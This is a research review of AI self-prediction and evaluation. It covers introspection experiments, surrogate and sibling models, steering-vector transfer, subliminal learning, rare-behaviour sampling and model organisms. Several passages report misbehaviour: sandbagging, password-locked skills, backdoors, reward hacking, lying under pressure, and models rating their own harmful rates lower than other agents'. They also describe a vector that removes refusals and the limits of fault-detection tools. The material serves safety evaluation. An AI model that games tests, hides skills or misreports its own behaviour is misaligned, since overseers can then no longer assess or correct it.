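GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and differ in many ways, so the 2024 results cannot separate the effect of similarity between models from the effect of privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test that separates them. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including versions of one model that differed only in their random seed.

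Each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Song and colleagues measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences, $\log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$. The other comes from asking the model, for instance, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, they computed the correlation $r_{AB}$ between $A$'s preferences when asked and $B$'s direct preferences. They then tested for an extra effect of being the same model, which one can write as

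$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B] + \text{error},$$

where $[A=B]$ is 1 if the two models are the same and 0 otherwise. If models become better predictors only by being more alike, $\beta_1$ is positive and $\beta_2$ is zero. Privileged access would make $\beta_2$ positive, because accuracy would jump when the predictor is the target itself.

Song and colleagues found that the correlation generally rose with similarity, with no evidence of a jump. Models that differed only in their seed predicted each other about as well as they predicted themselves. Pairs from unrelated families were the only category that differed significantly from a model paired with itself. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

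This doesn't refute the 2024 result, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues had also found little self-prediction without it. When asked, the models also gave answers that agreed only weakly with their direct preferences (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which left little room for a self-advantage to appear. Binder and colleagues trained their models but, unlike Song and colleagues, had no near-identical rival for the target, so neither study tested whether a trained model predicts itself better than a near-identical rival does.

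*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choices. Models could appear to introspect when they reported their own temperature, but they predicted it no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. A model can presumably infer its temperature from the text it has just written, which an outside model can also read.

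### Explaining activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, whose first version dates from November 2025, report privileged access to a model's internal workings. They trained "explainer" models on three kinds of question about a target:

- What kind of input activates a given feature, meaning a particular direction in the target's activations? If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
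- How does the output change if an activation from another input replaces the original? For example, one might run the target on "Paris is the capital of" and insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of".
- How does the answer change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, is missing?

In each case, the researchers obtained the correct answers with existing interpretability methods or by running the target. For the feature questions, they inserted the feature's vector into the explainer where a word would normally go. If the explainer's internal format differed from the target's, they added a layer to translate the vector and trained that layer along with the rest of the explainer.

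They report that the target had an advantage on all three kinds of question. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores shows how closely descriptions of its features matched reference descriptions, from 0 to 100. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted where those activations would be strong, measured as a correlation multiplied by 100.

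| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

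The target beats Qwen and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, so capability alone is not enough to match it. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, does as well as the target. If privileged access means information that no equally informed outsider can use, this tie is evidence against it. Li and colleagues also report that explainers did better the more they resembled the target. Their results on features therefore fit a gradual effect of similarity at least as well as a special relationship between a model and itself.

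Part of the effect comes from the format of the input. Pre-training the translation layer to align the two models' activations raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which suggests that it had scored low largely because it had trouble reading the vectors. Qwen also started with a random translation layer, so its low score may understate its ability. An outside model that reads only text doesn't have this problem.

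Another reason to doubt that these experiments isolate a model's access to itself is that Li and colleagues fine-tune the explainer but keep the target fixed. After training, even the "self-explainer" is therefore a slightly altered copy of the target.

### Three negative results from 2026

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, applies the cross-prediction test to the effects of editing a prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a function's output in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. The training question is whether renaming the parameters would change the answer, and the correct reply is yes. Another language model suggests the edits, but the correct replies come from running the target model. A claim that an edit matters counts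 as true if the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is at most 15 points.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other, then tested them on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per target. In both directions, the outside model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. To check whether training had changed the targets so much that they were no longer predicting themselves, the researchers ran a preliminary experiment with a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

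In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026), Zeng, Assis and Wang used nine types of question, including how likely an edit is to change the answer and how often some feature will appear in the output. They scored each model by how much it beat a simple guess, because always replying "no change" is usually right when few edits change the answer. They trained three open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions, and all three improved.

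Zeng and colleagues then had the trained models predict how likely an edit was to change one another's answers. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself, but self-prediction did have an advantage in the pairing of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general capability as on whether it is predicting itself.

In one failure the researchers chose as an illustration, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a programming problem would call any of a list of built-in functions. It predicted 92 per cent, reasoning that the standard solution uses one of them, `max()`. Only one of its five solutions called any of them. Five runs is a small sample, but if the true rate were 92 per cent, the chance of seeing at most one such solution in five would be about 2 in 10,000. Opus seems to have described how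 programmers usually solve the problem instead of simulating what it would write.

*Strangers to Themselves*, from September, found the same pattern in rates of behaviour across many situations. It covers nine evaluations, including tests of discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent. The table gives the correlation between each kind of forecast and the target's actual rates, averaged across models and evaluations.

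| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The target, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The target, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The target, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The target, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts of themselves, averaged, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
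| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The analyst's advantage over a target reading its own record is 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.19, but it varies between tests. The analyst scored 0.66 and the targets 0.21 in the test of lying under pressure. They were level in a test of sycophancy, and the targets did better in one of the tests of rule-breaking agents. Asking about the target rather than about AI agents in general brought no detectable benefit, since the 0.04 difference could easily be chance.

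The clearest evidence against self-knowledge is that models' forecasts from the exact questions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Naming the model had one consistent effect. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A developer who asks a model about its own bad behaviour should therefore expect an answer biased in the model's favour.

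### Why the results conflict

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation. *Would this change your answer?* points out that Li and colleagues found privileged access with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when the edit removed a hint. That task is much narrower than the one in *Would this change your answer?*, which uses varied behaviours from realistic conversations. The paper suggests that both models may first have to learn the target's general habits from the data, and that neither has finished doing so with such varied data. If so, a self-advantage would appear with more training. The paper also suggests that the effect may just be fragile.

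The length of the behaviour probably matters too. A model might be able to compute a one-word answer before it writes anything, but it can't compute a long reply to a programmer in advance. Rates of behaviour are even harder for a model to simulate. *Strangers to Themselves* argues that the second character of a response can be present in the activations while the model processes the prompt, but that no single computation contains how often the model lies across hundreds of situations. Training can then teach the model its past rates, but not how to work out new ones. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved their narrow self-predictions, but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

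This account fits most but not all of the evidence. Binder and colleagues also tested predictions of whether hints would sway a model's answers, and found that models were no better at predicting themselves than other models were, although they used different models from Li and colleagues. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* still described whether language models have privileged access as a matter of debate.

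The decisive experiment would repeat Binder and colleagues' task using an outside model that was trained in the same way as the target, except for the random seed. Both models would then train on the same 30,000 examples to predict the target's behaviour. If the target were more accurate only by the amount expected from the two models' differences in behaviour, or by less, similarity between predictor and target would explain the 2024 result. A larger gap would be strong evidence of privileged access.

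### Likeness, capability and records

Similarity between the predictor and the target helps most when the prediction depends on details peculiar to the target, such as its exact words or the format of its activations. It can also reduce the amount of training data needed. When Li and colleagues trained a model to explain its own features, it needed only 0.8 per cent of the training data to match a method that copies the description of the most similar training feature. A closely related model explained those features just as well, so a developer might get the same benefit from using one, though this doesn't show that it would share the target's rare or dangerous behaviour.

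General capability matters more when the relevant clues are in the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which edits would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour. They had no training on Gemma's record and saw only the conversation in question. Given a random true claim and a random false one, they would rate the true claim as more probable about 80 per cent of the time. In the tests on Qwen and Llama, models trained on nearly 24,000 examples only approached or matched Opus, which had no such training. A trained surrogate should therefore have to beat a capable model that has no special knowledge of the target.

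However, more capable models don't seem to be better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, *Strangers to Themselves* found that frontier models' unaided self-predictions scored only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models. The interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

Records improve predictions whichever model reads them. In the same study, models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. Adding more records of the same kind eventually stops helping, as it did for GPT-4o after 10,000 examples of Llama's answers. Records of how other models behaved in the same situations being forecast were the most useful, with an average correlation of 0.53, but collecting them requires running several other models in those situations first.

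The results behind that average also varied widely between behaviours. Other models' records correlated with the target's behaviour at 0.83 for which academic subjects it does poorly in and at 0.89 for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models largely share these behaviours. On one of the two tests of agents that break rules, where models differ much more, the correlation was −0.09, and none of the study's 15 methods scored above 0.24.

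## Predicting from smaller, earlier or rerun versions of a model

If predictors do better the more they resemble the target, a developer should look for them among other versions of the target. Developers usually have several, because they train small models before large ones and save checkpoints during training. The tester gives one of these versions a prompt and treats its response as a prediction of the target's.

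Sibling models learn from the same text, including the same facts and bad advice, and the same training procedure rewards them for the same kinds of answers. Two models can also start from the same random weights if they have the same size and design, but models of different sizes can't, because the larger one has weights that the smaller one lacks.

Predictions from a smaller model can still fail because of the difference in scale. A small model that never breaks into a computer during a test may lack the skill, so the result is weak evidence of what a more skilled model in the same family would do. An earlier checkpoint can also be a poor guide, because companies usually train a model to refuse requests and to work as an agent after training it to predict text. A checkpoint from before that stage lacks the behaviours that testers most want to know about.

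The effect of the random seed is harder to predict. Song and colleagues found that models differing only in their seed predicted one another's grammatical preferences about as well as their own. But the training text contains a great deal of evidence about grammar. Two runs may behave more differently in situations where it contains little evidence, such as a rare request or an unusual conflict between instructions.

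### Why loss is easier to predict than behaviour

Developers do predict some properties of large models from small ones, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known early success. The property was loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted the curve

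$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $C$ is computing power and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss closely. However, the same report describes a test called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so a line through the earlier models would have pointed the wrong way.

Loss is easy to predict partly because it averages over a huge number of word fragments, so any one behaviour barely affects it. If a behaviour depends on one fragment in 100,000, and a larger model gives that fragment seven times the probability that a smaller one did, the average loss changes by about 0.00002, which is too little to see on the loss curve.

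Many behaviours also need a long run of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5 per cent of the time, because $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task about 61 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly, and testers who had only seen the smaller model fail would have little warning.

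### The evidence for small public analogs

Upadhyay and colleagues argue for public analog models by claiming that safety methods found in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. They argue that capabilities improve smoothly with size, so an intervention tested on an analog should have a predictable effect on the frontier model. That doesn't follow, because particular behaviours can change abruptly even when the average improves smoothly. Their more direct evidence comes from two studies of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely, as Wang and colleagues did with their average $h$.

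One of these studies is by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), whose first author also co-wrote the position paper. They studied a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Upadhyay and colleagues report that a steering vector found in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights suppressed the backdoor in that model. A small neural network then translated the vector into the activations of a 1.5-billion Qwen model and a 3-billion Llama model, where the trigger went from working almost every time to less than 5 per cent of the time.

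Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, add two details that the position paper leaves out. Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results when they used a simpler translator, a linear map plus a constant shift. They also trained their translator on the same data from which they derived the steering vectors, so it may work less well for behaviours that data doesn't cover.

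The figures on embedding maps come from *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025). An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word fragment, or token, inside a model. Many models use the same list to represent a token in the input and to score it as a possible next token, while others learn a separate "unembedding" for the scoring. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens, computed how similar every pair was within each model, and correlated these similarities across models of different sizes.

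Lee and colleagues found high correlations within most model families, but the Gemma 2 models resembled one another much less. In the larger Llama 3 models, which learn embeddings and unembeddings separately, the unembeddings matched those of the smaller models in the family but the embeddings did not. Upadhyay and colleagues summarise the result with fewer qualifications, as a correlation above 0.9 for models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

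Lee and colleagues then used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map between two models' unembeddings, and used the map to transfer steering vectors from one model to the other. (*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had already used a linear map to transfer a similar kind of control between GPT-2 models.) Vectors from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights mostly affected the 8-billion-weight model much as its own vectors did. The test covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, but the model only had to choose between two ready-made answers. Vectors transferred between GPT-2 models also reduced toxic text in most cases. The researchers multiplied these vectors by 20 in the three smaller models and by 4 in the largest, which suggests that the right strength does not transfer along with the direction.

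Bello and colleagues found separate support in Gemma 2. They used ten million tokens of text to fit a linear map with a constant shift between the activations of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. They then used the map to transfer a vector that stops the small model refusing harmful requests. It had about the same effect on the large model as a vector found directly in that model. This is a better test than a choice between two answers because the model wrote its own replies, though each point on their curve averages only 15 replies.

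There is decent evidence that related models represent some concepts in similar ways, and that a steering vector found in one can work in another. This is much weaker than being able to predict what the larger model will do. Suppose a small model refuses 30 per cent of harmful requests and its large relative refuses 90 per cent. The same steering vector might remove refusals from both, but a tester who saw only the small model would badly underestimate the large one's refusal rate. Fitting the map between the two models also requires the target's activations or unembeddings, so outsiders could look for vectors in a public analog, but the company would have to transfer them to the target.

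The sizes don't match the proposal either. If an analog has 0.5 to 5 per cent of the target's weights, the target is 20 to 200 times larger. The steering results for Qwen, Llama and Gemma involve jumps of at most eightfold, and the whole GPT-2 family spans a factor of about 12. Bello and colleagues say that nobody knows at what scale the transfer stops working, and they doubt whether a model with 100 million weights could steer one with 70 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that behaviours unique to frontier models might not appear in analogs, and that research on transfer is young. Their call for more of it is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "reliably".

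### What shared starting weights carry over

The proposed analogs would learn partly by imitating the frontier model, so it matters what a student model picks up from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences from lists of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student sometimes said cats when asked for its favourite animal. The experiment worked with GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and the open model Qwen2.5-7B when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues reported negative results for models with independent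 starting weights.

They also gave a mathematical reason, and a simple version of it goes as follows. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the training prompts, so that the teacher's outputs shift by about $J\Delta_T$. The student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$ (and a constant absorbed into it), its weights move by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, and therefore

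$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves against the teacher's direction, even if the prompts contain only numbers. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its $J$ is then different. The guarantee also covers only one small step and doesn't imply that any particular trait will show up in behaviour.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which shared properties matter. It used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose makers had trained several versions with different starting weights or data. Each student learned from a biased teacher's numbers, while control students learned from numbers produced by an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median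 rise among those students only.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
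| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. But it was far weaker between different models, even when they had most of their training in common. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped more than sharing the order of the data. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights, so neither starting weights nor data matters more in general.

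The teacher transmits part of its preference in a form that an unrelated model could also pick up. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 per cent.

The same study found that some checkpoints of a model were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one, while other checkpoints of that model were the reverse. A developer who tested how readily an earlier checkpoint acquired a teacher model's preferences could therefore misjudge the finished model.

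*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. If so, steering a model with its own cat vector should make it better at predicting numbers generated by a teacher given that instruction. It usually did when the teacher was the same model, but OLMo-3-7B's own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen2.5-7B's numbers. Steering did help two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, predict each other's numbers.

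Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on details of the fine-tuning and the test. One Qwen student learned from a teacher that favoured wolves, and its training examples all opened with Qwen's standard instructions. It mentioned wolves 50.4 per cent of the time when the test began with the same instructions, but 12.9 per cent without them. A model with no such training mentioned wolves 8.9 per cent of the time, so a test without the instructions would have missed most of the inherited trait.

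Both studies also report that the effect disappears when researchers train all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training in a 160-million-weight Pythia model, so it is still unclear how full training affects it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the possibility that a student of an owl-loving teacher picks up only the concept of owls, rather than the preference for them. Experiments with teachers that favour the trait cannot distinguish the two.

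All of this concerns what one model passes to another in training, so it bears only indirectly on siblings that are trained side by side. It does matter for the analog proposal, because hidden traits pass most strongly between models with the same starting weights, and an analog is too small to share its target's. An analog trained to imitate the frontier model's outputs may therefore lack tendencies that a same-sized copy would have inherited.

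### A small model that chooses the test questions

A sibling model can be useful even when its predictions aren't trusted. Suppose a developer has 10,000 test questions without answers and can afford to have experts answer 200. Choosing the 200 at random gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the target's average loss on the whole set. Active testing uses a surrogate to choose more informative questions. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for language models, by giving the surrogate a few answered examples in its prompt and not updating it afterwards.

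For each question $x$, the surrogate assigns a probability to every possible answer. The method then computes the target's expected loss on $x$ as if those probabilities were correct. This expected loss is large when the surrogate spreads its probability over several answers, or when the two models' predictions differ. The method picks questions with probability proportional to this loss.

Picking hard questions on purpose would make the target look worse than it is, so the estimate has to correct for the selection. With $N$ questions in the pool and $M$ answers to buy, let $\ell_m$ be the target's loss on the $m$-th question picked and $q_m$ the probability with which the method picked it. Let $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ be the probability that a purely random choice among the remaining questions would have given it. The estimate is

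$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right).$$

If the choice is purely random, $q_m$ equals $u_m$ and every weight $v_m$ equals 1. If the method makes a question more likely to be chosen than it would be at random, that question gets less weight. A poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every question has some chance of being chosen.

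Berrada and colleagues tested this on classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, mostly with older Llama 2 models. Active testing reduced the estimation error by a median of 32 per cent compared with choosing questions at random. A surrogate with 7 billion weights worked well for a target with 70 billion. The method still worked when it chose questions without using the target's predictions, picking those on which the surrogate was unsure.

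They also tried a method closer to trusting a surrogate's forecast, which uses the surrogate's answers instead of the experts' to compute the target's loss. The surrogate's mistakes then directly affect the result, and this method did considerably worse except on one combination of task and target.

The best surrogate isn't always a model from the same family. On a harder set of exam questions, Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters was an efficient surrogate for testing Llama models, which Berrada and colleagues attribute to the difference between the families. If two models make the same mistakes, they will agree on those questions, and the method is less likely to pick them.

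The method failed most clearly on film reviews when the surrogate and the target were both 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The cause was wrong labels in the dataset, which affected 75 per cent of the 45 reviews on which the target's loss was highest. Presumably both models gave the true answer a high probability, so the method rarely picked these reviews and gave them very large weights when it did. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate did not have this problem.

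### A small model that supplies the prompts

Active testing estimates an average, and an average can hide a rare harmful act. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour directly with a method called RareTrap. They study two costly faults, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Their method uses a surrogate, but the surrogate never predicts what the target will do. It contributes only its vocabulary and its embeddings, which turn random numbers into prompts:

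1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, use a fixed formula to convert the numbers into a point among the surrogate's embeddings.
3. Choose the surrogate's token nearest to each point, and join the 40 tokens into text.
4. Send the text to the target and measure its response.

The prompts are mostly meaningless strings, but they come from a well-defined distribution. To reach rare responses, the method starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest responses, which sets a length cut-off. It then makes small changes to the random numbers that generated those prompts, keeps only new prompts whose responses are at least as long as the cut-off, and repeats the process with a higher cut-off. For Qwen3-14B, using its own embeddings, the cut-offs were 440 and then 645 tokens. About 331 of the 1,000 prompts in the last group produced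 responses longer than 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.331 = 0.0033$. This took 2,800 calls to the target model.

Changing the surrogate often changed the estimate greatly. The table compares estimates for each target using prompts made from the target's own embeddings and from those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model.

| Target and fault | Target's own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
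|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B, long responses | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, long responses | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B, long responses | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B, long responses | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| Qwen3-14B, repetition | 0.00041 | 0.0061 |

The two figures for Nemotron differ by a factor of 59, yet they don't contradict each other. If $r(M(x))$ is the length of target $M$'s response to prompt $x$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, each estimate concerns

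$$p_S(\tau) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu_S}\big[r(M(x)) \ge \tau\big],$$

where $\mu_S$ is the distribution of prompts that surrogate $S$ produces. A different surrogate has different tokens in different places, so the same random numbers become different text, and the two estimates answer different questions.

For Qwen3-14B, which shares a vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B, the two estimates nearly coincide for long responses, as Eshra and colleagues observe, but the estimates for repetition differ by a factor of about 15. The two sets of prompts were therefore not equivalent, even though the models are from the same family. The conversion formula also affects response length. When the researchers kept Nemotron's own embeddings and the same random numbers but used a simpler formula, the median response fell from over 20,000 tokens to 592.

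In four set-ups, the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling, so the method seems to estimate the intended quantity correctly, at least for probabilities in that range. It can also compare models on identical prompts if the surrogate stays the same. With Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, the estimated probability of exceeding 20,000 tokens was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning effort. But the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts to Claude, so the comparison partly reflects the filter.

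Eshra and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as a rate in real use. To get such a rate, a developer would need a formula that turns random numbers into the prompts users write, in their true proportions.

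## Surrogates built to have the fault under study

Tests on a target's relatives can only reveal faults that at least one of them already has. Some of the faults that worry developers most, such as deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills, may never have appeared in any model they can examine, or may have appeared without anyone noticing. Researchers who want to study such a fault therefore train a model, called a model organism, to have it. They can then observe how the fault works, try out ways of removing it, and check the tests that are supposed to detect it. When a test finds nothing in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the fault is absent or the test missed it, but they know a model organism has the fault because they put it there.

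### How researchers make one

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models harmless faults, such as a preference for Italian food, to stand in for dangerous ones like deception. They started with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with public training data, and used another language model to help produce pairs of replies in which one reply shows the preference. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method, to adjust the model's weights so that the reply showing the preference became more probable relative to the other.

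When tested, one version showed the preference in 14.5 per cent of its replies to 435 relevant prompts, compared with 3.0 per cent for the original model, and in none of its replies to 1,000 general prompts. The second figure matters as much as the first, because if the model brought up pasta when someone asked about tax, any tester would notice, and the organism would be no use for comparing detection methods.

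### Kinds of organism and what each can support

Biologists use ordinary laboratory mice, mice with a gene removed to find out what the gene does, and strains that reliably develop a disease. AI researchers mostly use "model organism" for the equivalent of the disease-prone strains. In *Three types of model organism*, Ward (2026) divides AI model organisms by purpose into worst-case, natural and constructed. A reader suggested adding models with a piece of their training left out, and someone replied that those count as natural. The table lists them separately and adds ordinary models.

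| Kind | Example | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model studied in depth | Google's open Gemma models | A guess about other models trained in the usual way |
| Model with part of its training left out | A chat model that never learned to refuse requests | A claim about what that part of training does |
| Constructed to have the fault | A model trained to scheme according to a written specification | A guess about how a system with that fault would behave |
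| Worst case | A model that hides a skill unless the prompt contains a password | A claim that a safeguard can cope with a very hard case |
| Natural | A model that misbehaves widely after training on narrowly harmful examples | A claim that realistic training can produce the fault |

An ordinary model such as Gemma is useful as an example of a group of models. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, a paper on biology, describes zebrafish in the same way, as examples of vertebrates in general, while rodents in medical research also stand in for humans specifically. A claim about a group can hold despite a few exceptions, but a developer about to release a particular model needs to know whether that model is one of them.

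The argument for using worst-case organisms is that if the fault is harder to catch in the organism than in the target, a safeguard that works on the organism should also work on the target. A safeguard that fails on the organism may still be good enough for the target. The argument needs evidence that the organism is the harder case. One reader complained that people merely hope it is, and Ward replied that the method requires good reason to believe it.

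A natural organism is better evidence that a fault could arise in practice, but a developer can't infer from it how often the fault arises or whether the target has it. Constructed organisms are harder to learn from, because some of their behaviour may come from the construction method. Ward wants researchers to build several organisms with the same fault by independent methods, and to have more confidence in behaviour that appears in all of them.

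### The same fault, trained in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues did something similar, but they compared how easily researchers could detect the fault rather than how the organisms behaved. The first version of their study had 54 organisms and the revised version has 61. Besides the preference for Italian food, the faults were false beliefs about baking cakes and a fixation on submarines in conversations about the military.

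Most organisms acquire their fault in a separate stage after ordinary training. The team tried three versions of that stage: DPO on pairs of replies, fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate the fault, and fine-tuning on documents that describe it. They ran each version with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, for six methods in total. A seventh method, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident, mixed the examples into the model's original DPO training, where they made up less than 2.5 per cent of the data.

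An organism that shows its fault more often may be easier to diagnose, so the team adjusted the training until all the organisms with a given fault showed it at similar rates. For the OLMo models, the rates were roughly 23 to 31 per cent for the cake beliefs and 9 to 15 per cent for Italian food. The team then tried to identify the faults with four tools that use a model's activations. The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second tool adds the difference between the organism's and the original model's activations to the model as it writes, and a language model then guesses the fault from the resulting text. The other two translate activations into likely words.

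The tools' success varied widely between organisms with the same fault, and the training method that made a fault easiest to find often differed from one fault to another. The one fairly consistent pattern was that organisms that acquired the fault during the original DPO stage were almost always the hardest or second hardest to diagnose with the oracle or by steering.

The revised study also trained 96 student models to imitate the organisms, using a different base model from the teacher's. The table shows how often, on average, the oracle led to the right diagnosis.

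| How the model acquired its fault | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Mixed into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Student of an organism trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Student of an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of an organism with a separate DPO stage | 6.0% |
| Student of an organism with the fault mixed into the original DPO stage | 4.8% |

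A developer who tested the oracle only on directly trained organisms would badly overestimate its chance of finding the same fault in most of the students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a separate training stage often uses text whose unnatural style leaves traces in the activations. A student learns from its teacher's replies, which are mostly in an ordinary style, so it picks up the fault without those traces.

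If that is right, unrelated training data should also hide the fault, as Minder and colleagues had found in earlier work. Here the effect was inconsistent. Adding unrelated data made the fault clearly harder to find in two of eight comparisons using the oracle on OLMo models, made it clearly easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four. The source of the training text also mattered. Organisms trained on newly generated text about submarines were generally harder to diagnose than those trained on the original text, even with the same method and a similar rate of submarine talk.

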